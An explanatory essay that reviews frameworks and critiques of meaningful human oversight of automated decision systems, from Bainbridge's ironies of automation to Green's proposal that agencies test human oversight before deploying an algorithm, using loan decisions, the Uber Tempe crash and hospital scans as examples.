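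Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Kozlovski (2025) summarises the theory in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. A person is responsible for an action if she can recognise and respond to the relevant reasons, and if the decision is her own rather than the product of drugs or manipulation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these two requirements into conditions, which they call tracking and tracing, for a system made up of people and machines.

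Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* stresses that this is very different from the usual engineering idea of control. The system's behaviour has to change when its controllers' reasons and goals change, but nobody needs to be steering, and a driver's hands on the wheel don't guarantee that a car meets the condition.

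The tracking condition is useful for identifying logic failures, such as the system that rightly refused an applicant but did so because of her postcode and not her outgoings. That system fails the condition, assuming the bank does not consider a postcode a good reason to refuse someone. If she halved her outgoings, the bank would no longer have a reason to refuse her, but the system would still do so.

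### Why one person has to understand

Tracing makes comprehension a condition of control. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians, quotes the original wording, under which a system's actions should be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" in at least one person who designs or interacts with it. Kozlovski gives a later version, in which at least one person must be able to understand what the system can do and must also appreciate their own moral responsibility for what it does.

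If no such person exists, the system is not under meaningful human control, no matter how many people have a stop button. On this point the theory is closer to the sceptics' view than to that of a manager who thinks a sign-off is enough.

But the person who understands the system does not have to be its operator. Suppose an engineer at the provider knows that the bank's system sometimes mistakes one-off payments for wages, and accepts responsibility for the consequences. The system might then meet the tracing condition even if the loan officer does not know about the fault. That would help a court or an investigator more than it would help the man with the redundancy payment, because the engineer never sees his file.

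An organisation also cannot meet the tracing condition just by naming someone as responsible. Kozlovski uses the example of the Uber crash. Designating the safety driver as responsible would not be enough, because the responsible person also needs suitable training and a system that allows them to act.

How much this person has to understand is unclear. Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how the system usually behaves, or whether the person needs expert knowledge of its inner logic, and says the theory is deliberately vague on this so that people can adapt it to different uses. The drawback is that an officer who has used the system for a year might meet the first standard but would certainly fail the second, and some of the engineers might fail it too.

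Kozlovski's main objection is that the theory requires a system to follow the balance of relevant reasons, but sometimes that balance does not favour any one action. A borderline applicant might have a strong need for the loan and a modest chance of repaying it. One system could refuse him and another could approve him, even if both had responded to every relevant reason. Kozlovski argues that this makes tracking and tracing harder to achieve. Designers would have to say who chooses in such cases, and on what basis.

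### Calvert's working principles

Calls for moral understanding do not tell engineers what to build. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025), a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, tries to provide that guidance. He reviewed work on defence, automated driving and health care, compared meaningful human control with five related ideas chosen with advice from six experts, and derived nine principles.

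Tracking and tracing are two of the nine. In Calvert's version, tracing requires people who are knowledgeable, capable and able to act, and who understand both what the system can and cannot do and that they may be held morally responsible for its behaviour.

Under several other principles, designers should distinguish between "proximal" control by people close to the system, such as the loan officer, and "distal" control by people further away, such as the provider, regulators and the public. They should analyse the whole arrangement, including how its parts interact, and involve a broad range of the people it affects. They should use the theory to design new systems and to evaluate those already in use.

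Another principle concerns improvement over time, where Calvert distinguishes between deliberate outside changes, such as a software update or a training course, and learning on the job by the person or the machine. The last two principles call for a clear division of roles between person and machine, and for backups in case one part fails. Calvert notes that backups were not part of the original theory.

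He illustrates the method with a hospital that uses AI for diagnosis. The hospital first lists its legal and ethical constraints and decides whether the physician, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible. It then chooses where people will intervene. For example, a physician approves each diagnosis before treatment, and the system alerts her when its confidence is low. Finally, doctors, administrators, regulators and patient groups help test the arrangement in practice and revise it.

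This could expose a chain of control that ends with someone who has no training, or a hospital where everyone thinks somebody else is responsible. But it might not expose a mistake the system makes with high confidence, such as classifying the redundancy payment as salary, because that would not trigger a low-confidence alert.

Calvert's framework is conceptual, and he collected no data. He concedes that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, because it depends on technical details of the AI system that he leaves aside. The framework is therefore more specific about who should be in control than about how to make a system respond to the right reasons. In earlier work on automated driving, he and his colleagues proposed a way to score how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. He says research on measuring this control is still under way and very specific to each field.

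### Supervisor or teammate

Designers who agree that human control can be built into a system disagree about how the operator and the machine should work together. In one tradition the operator is a supervisor who uses the machine, while in another the two are a team in which each can monitor, inform and take over from the other.

Calvert draws on the team tradition and describes co-active design, a method that Matthew Johnson and colleagues set out in 2014. Its principles are that team members can observe, predict and direct one another, and take over one another's tasks. Some of these could apply at the bank. The system could flag to the officer a statement that was hard to read, and she could tell it to ignore a payment and recalculate.

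Shneiderman cites the same work to reject it. He insists that computers are not teammates or collaborators, and that designers should use them to reduce people's workload and improve their performance. He worries about responsibility and wants designs to make it clear.

The two views recommend many of the same features, since a supervisor also needs to observe, direct and predict the machine. They differ more over what should happen when the officer's attention lapses. On the team view, it could make sense for the machine to notice this and take over some of her work. That might help her, but she would then be relying on the system she is supposed to check.

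### An oversight layer around the task

Gaube and colleagues offer the most detailed of the three frameworks. They separate the work that the AI system does, or helps someone to do, from the work of overseeing it. The task layer consists of the task, the AI system, any people who use it, and the rules and procedures around them. The oversight layer has its own task, staff and organisation, and sometimes its own technology. An organisation therefore has to say who supervises the system, what the supervisor is trying to prevent, which tools she has and how much time she gets.

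Oversight can be divided into at least three kinds. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system, the training or the procedures. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. At a bank, for example, an officer corrects the income recorded for one applicant, an analyst discovers that the system often misreads redundancy payments, and a compliance officer asks whether the bank may keep using it.

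In each kind of oversight, people follow the same loop. They monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and monitor the effects. They can also report problems they cannot fix themselves. The officer cannot retrain the system, but she can report the misread payment to someone who can. One person can hold more than one role, so the officer may both use the system and oversee it.

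Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of success. The easiest is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is harder, because the person has to notice a bad output that the system presents as normal. The hardest is synergy, in which the two together do better than either would alone. For the loan officer, synergy means overriding the system only on the loans where they disagree and she is right.

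### A head scan, step by step

Their main worked example is a system that looks for acute bleeding in CT scans of the head. It highlights suspicious areas, gives a probability of bleeding and moves urgent cases up the radiologist's list. The radiologist decides what the scan shows and signs the report. Senior radiologists audit diagnoses, and clinical safety officers watch for changes in the system's performance.

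Suppose a patient who has had brain surgery has a small new bleed, and the system gives it a low probability. The radiologist monitors the system by comparing its output with the image, the patient's history and any earlier scans. She assesses the risk by asking how likely a bleed is and what would happen if she missed it. She decides to override the system, and intervenes by correcting the report and alerting the neurosurgeons. She also records the disagreement.

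Some weeks later, a safety officer finds a cluster of similar disagreements, all in patients who have had surgery. The framework lists changes after surgery among the system's known weaknesses. The hospital's radiology governance committee restricts the system to patients who have not had surgery, and the clinical lead informs the vendor. If the problem is serious enough, a regulator can order retraining or withdraw the system's certification. The safety officer keeps watching the figures to see whether the restriction has worked.

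The framework also shows where this could go wrong. Monitoring requires availability, detection and interpretation, for the radiologist as well as for the officer with the misread bank statement.

Availability depends partly on timing. The scan is on the computer, but if the system has put it near the bottom of the list, the doctor may open it too late. The hospital could limit how long any scan can wait. Detection may fail because the system highlights a harmless area and draws her eye away from the bleed. Interpretation may fail because a calcium deposit can look like blood. Feedback on past cases would help her tell them apart.

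To intervene, the radiologist must be capable of it, and the intervention must be feasible. Capability covers her authority, skill, willingness to act, grasp of the situation and coordination with colleagues. Feasibility depends on the circumstances. Correcting one report is easy, but if the system raises dozens of false alarms in a shift, she may not have time to investigate each one. Suspending the system would stop the alarms but might also delay urgent cases. She therefore needs to know what problems intervening would cause, as well as whether the system is wrong.

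This improves on a rule that only requires a competent person, because if a bleed goes unreported, the hospital can ask which precondition failed and change that part of the arrangement. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, oversight requires knowledge, which monitoring provides, and causal power, which intervention provides.

### Trying the template in four domains

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template of headings and prompts for documenting an oversight arrangement. Teams of co-authors with relevant expertise then filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and diagnosis from head scans.

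The hiring case is one of the better arguments that systems can be designed to stay under human control. The imagined system transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor audio causes errors in the transcript, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. The template proposes a tool that warns the hiring manager about poor audio and high error rates in the transcript. Once she knows that a transcript may contain errors, she can judge the interview herself without understanding how the system calculates a score. A technician also compares scores across groups to find problems that no single interview would reveal.

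The operator of an automated insulin system is usually the patient. A sensor measures her glucose and a pump adjusts her insulin, sometimes while she sleeps. If the reading seems wrong, she can compare it with symptoms such as shakiness or sweating, check her blood with a finger prick, and turn the automation off. Air traffic controllers can compare their system's predictions with radar and pilots' reports.

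In all four domains, the operator has some evidence independent of the system's conclusion and enough skill to use it. This may matter more than any explanation of the system's inner workings. A loan officer with the original bank statement is in a similar position if the bank gives her time to read it. But the warning about poor audio works only because someone already knew that poor audio was a problem, and there would be no warning for a fault that nobody had anticipated.

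In the hiring case, the team filling in the template realised that the two people formally responsible for oversight might each leave the work to the other. Gaube and colleagues report that the template helped people reflect systematically in every domain and brought out risks they might otherwise have overlooked. They also found that a thorough answer required people who knew the job, people who knew the technology and people who knew governance and ethics.

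These results concern how usable the template is. Gaube and colleagues do not report that anyone caught more errors, or that fewer patients or job applicants came to harm. They had no comparison group, and the people who filled in the template had helped to write the paper. Staff at a busy hospital might find the template harder to use, or might fill it in carelessly.

In the template, an organisation also describes its operators' abilities, which is easier than testing them. The air traffic entry describes controllers as highly trained and infeasible oversight as "almost unheard of" in their field. Both statements may be true, but an organisation with poorly trained staff could write something similar. For example, a bank could fill in the whole template even if its officer does not recognise redundancy pay.

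### What each framework assumes about the operator

Shneiderman assumes a user who knows what she wants and can tell from the screen whether she is getting it. This assumption fits the camera well, the pain pump fairly well, and lending less well. A loan officer may not know what a good decision looks like until long after she has decided.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assume less about the operator, since the person who understands the system may work elsewhere, but they do assume that somebody can understand it well enough to take responsibility for it. If the system's behaviour surprises even its developers, naming more people as responsible will not satisfy the tracing condition. Calvert is also optimistic about experience, expecting users to get better at exercising control as they learn how the system behaves and what their role is. That may happen when they regularly see its mistakes,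 but an officer who sees months of apparently good recommendations could also learn to stop checking them.

Gaube and colleagues make the fewest assumptions. They say an organisation has to provide attention, skill, motivation and time, and they warn that using AI may erode the expertise needed to oversee it. They also say that people may be unable to oversee some systems of interacting AI agents in real time, and that these systems may need limits set before deployment. But their framework still depends heavily on their radiologist being able to read a scan without the system's help.

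The evidence for the three approaches is also uneven. Shneiderman relies on examples, including lifts and cameras that people already use successfully, but does not test whether designers who follow his chart produce safer systems. Kozlovski lists applications of meaningful human control to surgical robots, medical diagnosis, smart homes and military drones, which suggests that people in different fields find the theory useful for analysing a design. No trial has tested Calvert's version. Gaube and colleagues have tried out their template, but only for planning and documenting oversight. None of these works compares how many errors operators catch with and without the recommended design.

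## The case that control without understanding is a false safeguard

Sceptics argue that an operator cannot control a system she does not understand, so they doubt that a better screen or job description would be enough for many of the systems that worry lawmakers. They add that her presence can make things worse, because managers, courts and the public become less vigilant when they believe somebody is checking.

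### Bainbridge's impossible task

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who think of operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators also have to monitor the automatic system for failures.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

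She thought another problem was more serious, and it would affect even an operator who never got tired. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person does.
2. The computer works faster, considers more factors and applies more exact criteria, so a person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly.
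3. The operator can therefore judge only whether each decision seems acceptable.
4. But if the organisation uses the computer because human judgement is inadequate for these decisions, the operator has no sound basis for saying which of them to accept.

Bainbridge concludes that the operator's task is impossible.

The argument is weaker than it looks if the computer is only better on average. In the earlier example, the loan officer made more mistakes than the bank's system but was still right on 8 of the 26 applications where they disagreed. To show that her task is impossible, a sceptic also has to show that she can't tell which 8 they are.

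That depends partly on whether checking an answer is easier than producing it. Solving a sudoku may take half an hour, while checking a finished one takes a minute or two. The misread redundancy payment is similarly easy to spot, provided the screen shows the officer which payment the system counted as salary.

Bainbridge notes that catastrophic failures are relatively easy to spot, and recommends that automatic systems fail obviously. Some systems instead mask a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Where an operator has to check the details of a computer's decisions, she wants the computer to use methods and a speed the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

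A forecast is much harder to check. Suppose the system gives an applicant a 70 per cent chance of default. Nothing in the file shows whether 70 is the right number, and a later default would not show it either, since people with a 40 per cent risk often default too. The officer could compare the score with her own forecast, but hers is probably less accurate. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies much better to the risk score than to the income figure behind it.

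Checking can also be possible but not worth doing. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. An officer who reads every bank statement from start to finish would catch the redundancy payment, but the bank bought the system to save her that work.

Bainbridge did not want to remove people from automated systems, and she expected them to remain heavily involved. She thought they could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. Her advice included better alarms and regular practice, partly because unused skills fade. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.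 In 2017 Barry Strauch, a retired accident investigator, returned to her argument in *Ironies of Automation*, a tribute that borrows her title, and concluded that the problems she identified were still unresolved.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) raises for lawmakers the doubts that Bainbridge raised for engineers. He collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government: 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents about American tools that score criminal defendants or families reported for child neglect. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision.

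Green classified each document by the principle it emphasised most:

| Principle | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The GDPR | A token human is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Preserve human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | People tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse |
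| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and the usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

The first flaw he identifies is that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. Algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but when people override the advice, they are usually wrong to do so. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, regularly reject a tool's advice to release a defendant, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

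The rules on "meaningful" input require more of the operator. According to Green, they generally require her to be able to disagree with the algorithm, to understand how it works, and to consider all the relevant information without depending on it. Green argues that judges already have the power to disagree and often use it badly, that studies of explanations have had mostly discouraging results, and that people keep deferring to automated advice even after training.

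The other flaw Green identifies in oversight policies is that they legitimise faulty algorithms. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew about concerns over errors and bias, but it relied on judges to use their discretion and required a list of warnings to accompany the score. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

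Green thinks this reasoning is self-defeating. If the score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to a judge. If it is supposed to improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences, so the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do that. In his view, a policymaker who would not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

Green's survey is more convincing as a criticism of policymakers, who rarely cited evidence that oversight works, than as a measure of how often oversight fails. He found the documents by searching for recent laws and reading academic papers and news stories, so they are not a representative sample. Ten of the 14 documents about discretion concern the American risk tools. The survey covers the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, not the final law.

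Green's evidence on human performance comes from other people's studies, many of them about predictive scores, which are the hardest outputs to check. The findings are not unanimous. One evaluation found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. Green says that how much oversight could improve is an open empirical question, though he doubts that training and design could fix it completely.

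### The moral crumple zone

Oversight policies also affect who gets the blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators, who could have been more careful but had not chosen the system. Green points out that the chief himself had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

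*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had limited control over it, and this protects the technology. Elish says this is more than ordinary scapegoating because the structure of the system helps produce it. For example, regulators certify an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it hands over on time and the plane crashes, the autopilot has worked correctly by that standard, so the failure can only be the pilot's.

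One of her cases is the Uber crash of March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, in which the car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. KPBS (2019) reported from the official investigation that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and he did not rule out charges against the operator.

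The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and determines their causes, but does not assign blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and insufficient measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture.

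The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Tempe is therefore not a pure example of a moral crumple zone, because the operator had more control than the term suggests. The task was also within human endurance, since the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes, less than Bainbridge's half-hour limit, and the investigators ruled out fatigue.

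But the NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, and found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk. Both were at fault, the operator for looking at her phone and Uber for relying so heavily on her not to. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that criminal liability fell on the operator, and criticises the law for not holding the company accountable. Elish's idea explains this unequal division of liability better than it explains the crash.

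The person nearest to an accident does not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it properly.

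### A person with no stated purpose

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price explain in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) how laws come to give people such ill-defined jobs. A lawmaker worries that an algorithm lacks something, such as compassion or common sense, and adds a person to supply it. The scholars call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". The lawmaker assumes the combination will have the strengths of both, but people and machines working together also create new problems. Bainbridge made a similar complaint in 1983, writing that such lists ignore how people and machines fit together.

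A law written this way often does not specify what the person is there to do. Her job might be to correct errors, justify the decision, treat the applicant with dignity, take responsibility, or slow the process down. These jobs have different requirements. A loan officer who corrects errors needs the bank statement and time to read it. If her job is to treat the applicant with dignity, she probably needs to talk to him. If it is to slow the bank down, a backlog of applications is enough. Unless the bank knows which job it wants her to do, it cannot tell whether she is doing it well.

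A disputed report about the war in Gaza suggests how little scrutiny human approval might involve. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, in which six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. One said officers usually spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

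The allegation depends on anonymous testimony, and the denial depends on the army's own account of its procedures, so outsiders can't easily tell which is right. If the officers' account is right, somebody checked and approved each strike. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm that a target is a man, but it is very unlikely to be enough to find out whether the system was right to call him a militant.

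### Three degrees of involvement

Chiodo and colleagues try to specify exactly how much a person contributes, using a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is an imaginary computer that can pause, ask an outside source, called the oracle, a question, and continue with the answer. In their model, the human is the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers send the computation down different paths and those paths do not all have the same possible results. Chiodo and colleagues do not count the power to stop the machine as a real query.

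They distinguish three arrangements by the number of real queries:

- In trivial monitoring there are none. The machine computes its answer without the person, who can only let it continue or stop it. At the bank, the officer could block a letter from going out but could not change the decision in it.
- In an endpoint action there is exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer is the result. The officer sees the score and chooses whether to approve or refuse the loan. In mathematical terms, this is a many-one reduction.
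- In an involved interaction there is more than one, and there may be no limit fixed in advance. The system asks the officer whether a payment is a regular wage, recalculates, and then asks about something else. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

An officer who must release every letter but cannot alter any of them is in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal test, but is only a trivial monitor in Chiodo and colleagues' newer classification. The newer classification is useful here because it lets us identify a sign-off that contributes nothing to the content of a decision.

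Chiodo and colleagues' classification fits some real cases badly. It makes the Tempe operator a trivial monitor, but she could take the wheel and steer, which is more than stopping a computation. They also admit that people do not behave like abstract oracles. For example, a system could ask a person 20 yes-or-no questions, or show them one list with an entry for every possible combination of answers. The two are mathematically similar, but the list would have more than a million entries.

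Chiodo and colleagues sort the ways human control can fail into five classes, which they drew up from consultations with start-ups and then compared with published research. The machine can fail, as when Uber's software did not recognise a pedestrian. The workflow can fail, for instance by warning the operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The interface between person and machine can fail if it hides what the operator needs to see or lets her watch a video instead of the road. The person can fail through bias, tiredness or inattention, and this is the only class that a search for "human error" would find. Finally, outside pressures such as unreasonable laws or workplace demands can cause failures.

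They prefer involved interactions because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, which breaks one large black box into a series of smaller ones. If the system asks the officer whether the redundancy payment is a wage, she learns that the payment matters and can correct the mistake before it affects the score.

But Chiodo and colleagues think this makes responsibility harder to assign. If the officer answers thirty questions and the bank then makes a bad loan, it may be unclear which answer, or which of the machine's steps in between, was decisive. If she only approves the final result, everyone knows what she did, but the system's reasoning stays hidden. They call this an unavoidable trade-off between explainability and legal responsibility.

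"Unavoidable" seems too strong. The three arrangements have mathematical definitions, but explainability and responsibility do not, and the trade-off does not follow from the mathematics. A bank that recorded all thirty answers could change one, rerun the system and see whether the loan would still have gone through. This would not work for a system that adapts to its user or gives different results each time, but for many scoring systems it would show quite clearly whose answer mattered.

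The clear responsibility in the simpler arrangements may also be misleading. The officer's signature proves that she approved the loan, but not that she could have known it was a bad one. Chiodo and colleagues share this concern and don't want courts to make her a scapegoat. Where nobody can tell which step caused the harm, they suggest courts look at British cases about workers who developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. In those cases, each employer had to pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused, even though nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease.

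### The defenders' replies

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of these examples and still argue that they are evidence only against badly designed oversight. The Tempe crash gives them a good deal of support. Uber could have supervised its operators, taken complacency seriously and kept the car's standard safety features on, and the NTSB's finding about reaction time suggests that an attentive operator could have made a difference. Chiodo and colleagues, though critical, also attribute most failures to poor integration of the person into the system. Even Green considers some designs promising, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice.

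This reply works well for errors that a better arrangement would make visible, including the misread payment. It works less well for a risk score that nobody can check one file at a time, however good the screen is. It also does not answer Green's objection to tools he considers unjust even when accurate, such as facial recognition used by police. Better oversight would make these tools harder to oppose, because the agency could point to the quality of its checks.

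Defenders also argue that removing the person removes the last check. An officer may notice something that no designer thought of, such as the applicant's brother answering every question for him. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more generally that engineers tend to treat variation in how people perform as a fault to eliminate, when it is an indispensable asset without which few of the usual safety measures would work. According to Chiodo and colleagues, Crootof, Kaminski and Price also regard a person who can only stop the process as important for safety. Noticing a problem also takes less skill than fixing it, so an operator who could never do the machine's job might still know when to stop it.

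Green agrees that governments should not remove people and let algorithms run alone. But a person making the final check can do harm as well as good. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the automatic safety system started backup pumps to cool the reactor, but the operators shut them off because they thought there was too much water. Elish explains that the control room had no direct indicator of the water level and that the readings misled the operators. Defenders of human control can fairly blame the bad design, but sceptics can reply that the operators had the power to intervene without the understanding to use it, and that the plant would have been safer if they had left the pumps alone.

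Organisations may also remove other protections because they count on the operator. Uber's software was designed to rely on the operator to intervene, so it could not brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and the NTSB found that this removed a layer of safety. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's systems available while its own software was driving.

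The same trust can build gradually. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 14 interviews with experts in AI, security and investigations, reports that as AI agents prove useful, operators review their work less critically and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. This is expert opinion, not a measurement, but it suggests a check can weaken without anyone deciding to remove it.

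An operator who misses half of a system's errors is still valuable if the organisation keeps its other safeguards. If it drops them because it has an operator, people may be less safe than with a more cautious design and no operator. Green would therefore require agencies to prove that people can oversee a particular system before adopting it, and would assume until then that people cannot.

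## The case for placing control with institutions

People who favour institutional oversight want the organisation to do most of the controlling, through approval, testing, audit and review. If agencies have to prove that people can oversee a system before adopting it, the most important decision comes before anyone uses it. By the time a bank's loan officer opens her first file, for example, the bank has already bought the system, designed her screen and set her daily quota. She can reject its recommendations but can't stop the bank from using it.

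An organisation can also see patterns that a single officer can't. Suppose the system mistakes a one-off payment for wages in one application in 500. An officer who handles 20 files a day will see this mistake about once every five weeks, and may think each case is a fluke. A bank with 100 such officers will see about four a day, so an analyst who compares several months of bad loans has a fair chance of spotting the cause. Gaube and colleagues include this kind of work in their systemic and compliance layers, where staff can demand more evidence or restrict access to a system. Green makes institutional control the main safeguard.

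### Green's two stages

Under Green's proposal, a government agency that wants to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions must first write a report that justifies using it and gives evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public, or a body accountable to it, must approve the report before the agency may use the algorithm.

The report first addresses whether the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Some uses cross a "red line", meaning that no amount of accuracy or supervision would make them acceptable. Green's examples are facial recognition and predictive policing. For other uses, the agency considers how much the decision depends on discretion, meaning judgement about a person's particular circumstances, and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must prove accurate and fair at this task in rigorous tests, and its code, training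 data and development must be transparent. Higher stakes require stronger evidence. Whether staff trust the algorithm doesn't matter, because people often trust bad algorithms and distrust good ones.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people |
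| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to work with an algorithm has to test the two together. Green suggests starting with quick laboratory or online experiments on members of the public, then repeating them with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The agency may adopt the algorithm only if the results suggest that decisions will improve and that people can oversee it as expected. After adoption, the agency also has to monitor how people use the algorithm, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities, because judges' use of such tools has changed over time.

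Green points to existing procedures for the public review. Under a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a city department that wants surveillance technology must publish a report on its uses and effects. The City Council discusses the report at an open meeting and then approves or rejects the proposal. State and federal agencies could follow the existing procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes its proposal, accepts comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

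In 2022 Green found that several policies required agencies or vendors to assess algorithms in advance, but none required them to test people and algorithms together before deployment. Spain's guide to Article 14, with its use of planted errors, has since come closer to requiring such tests, but it is not binding. Green also expects his procedure to change who takes the blame, because if a system does harm, people will ask why the agency's leaders adopted it. He would not make operators immune from blame, but he doesn't think leaders should blame them for failing at a job that nobody had shown they could do.

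### The lender as a public agency

If the lender were a public agency, Green's procedure would apply to it. A coalition of 62 civil society organisations singled out five uses when it asked the EU for red lines, and credit scoring was not among them, so the agency could probably move on to discretion and trustworthiness.

Its system reads an applicant's income from bank statements, which takes little discretion, and predicts the chance of default. Green thinks machine learning may suit pure prediction, but not decisions that balance a prediction against other factors. Approving a loan requires that kind of balancing. Under his approach, the system would probably read the statements and the officer would make the final decision, seeing the risk score only if a trial found that it helped.

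For the trial, the agency could use 400 old loans where it knows whether the borrower repaid. Suppose the system makes the right recommendation on 360 of them, officers working alone get 320 right, and officers working with the system get 352 right. The system has raised the officers' accuracy from 80 to 88 per cent, which is one of the things Green wants the agency to show.

But he also wants evidence that they can oversee it. Suppose the officers corrected 10 of its 40 errors and overruled 18 of its 360 correct recommendations. They missed three quarters of the errors, and the decisions would have been better if they had never intervened. Reporting only the rise from 80 to 88 per cent would hide this. The trial also provides no evidence about sound applicants whom the agency has always turned away, because the agency never found out whether they would have repaid.

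If the agency still wants the system, it publishes the report. A debt adviser might ask why the system uses postcodes, and a councillor might ask how it treats seasonal workers. The council could then refuse permission for the system, in which case the officer would never have to deal with it.

A private bank has no electorate, so a regulator would have to act for the public. The EU's AI Act relies heavily on technical standards and conformity assessments to check high-risk systems before they reach the market. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that this could shift regulatory power to private actors and weaken democratic oversight.

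### Institutionalised distrust

Laux supports Green's demand for evidence, but he worries that the people who do the checking, including auditors, may be incompetent or have reasons to do the job badly. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, independent courts and the separation of powers protect people if an official is incompetent or corrupt.

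Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI. Institutions should justify their arrangements, limit how long auditors serve, make some decisions collectively, limit each body's powers, let people challenge decisions, and be open about how oversight works.

Under these principles, an organisation should test overseers' competence rather than rely on job titles alone. The skills they need depend on the role. A doctor who uses a diagnostic system needs to know medicine and how to work with the system, while someone who audits it for bias may need statistics more than a full medical education. Courts may give the job of oversight to the judges who use the system, an arrangement that *Judges-in-the-loop?* examines. Under Laux's approach, someone else would still have to check those judges.

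Pay can reward the wrong behaviour. An auditor who hopes a developer will hire her again has a reason to be lenient, so Laux suggests rotating auditors, even though this may sacrifice some expertise. He also wants tests of how incentives affect operators, though he does not propose a pay scheme for them. The bank could test whether officers who earn a bonus for each closed loan miss more planted errors than officers on a fixed salary.

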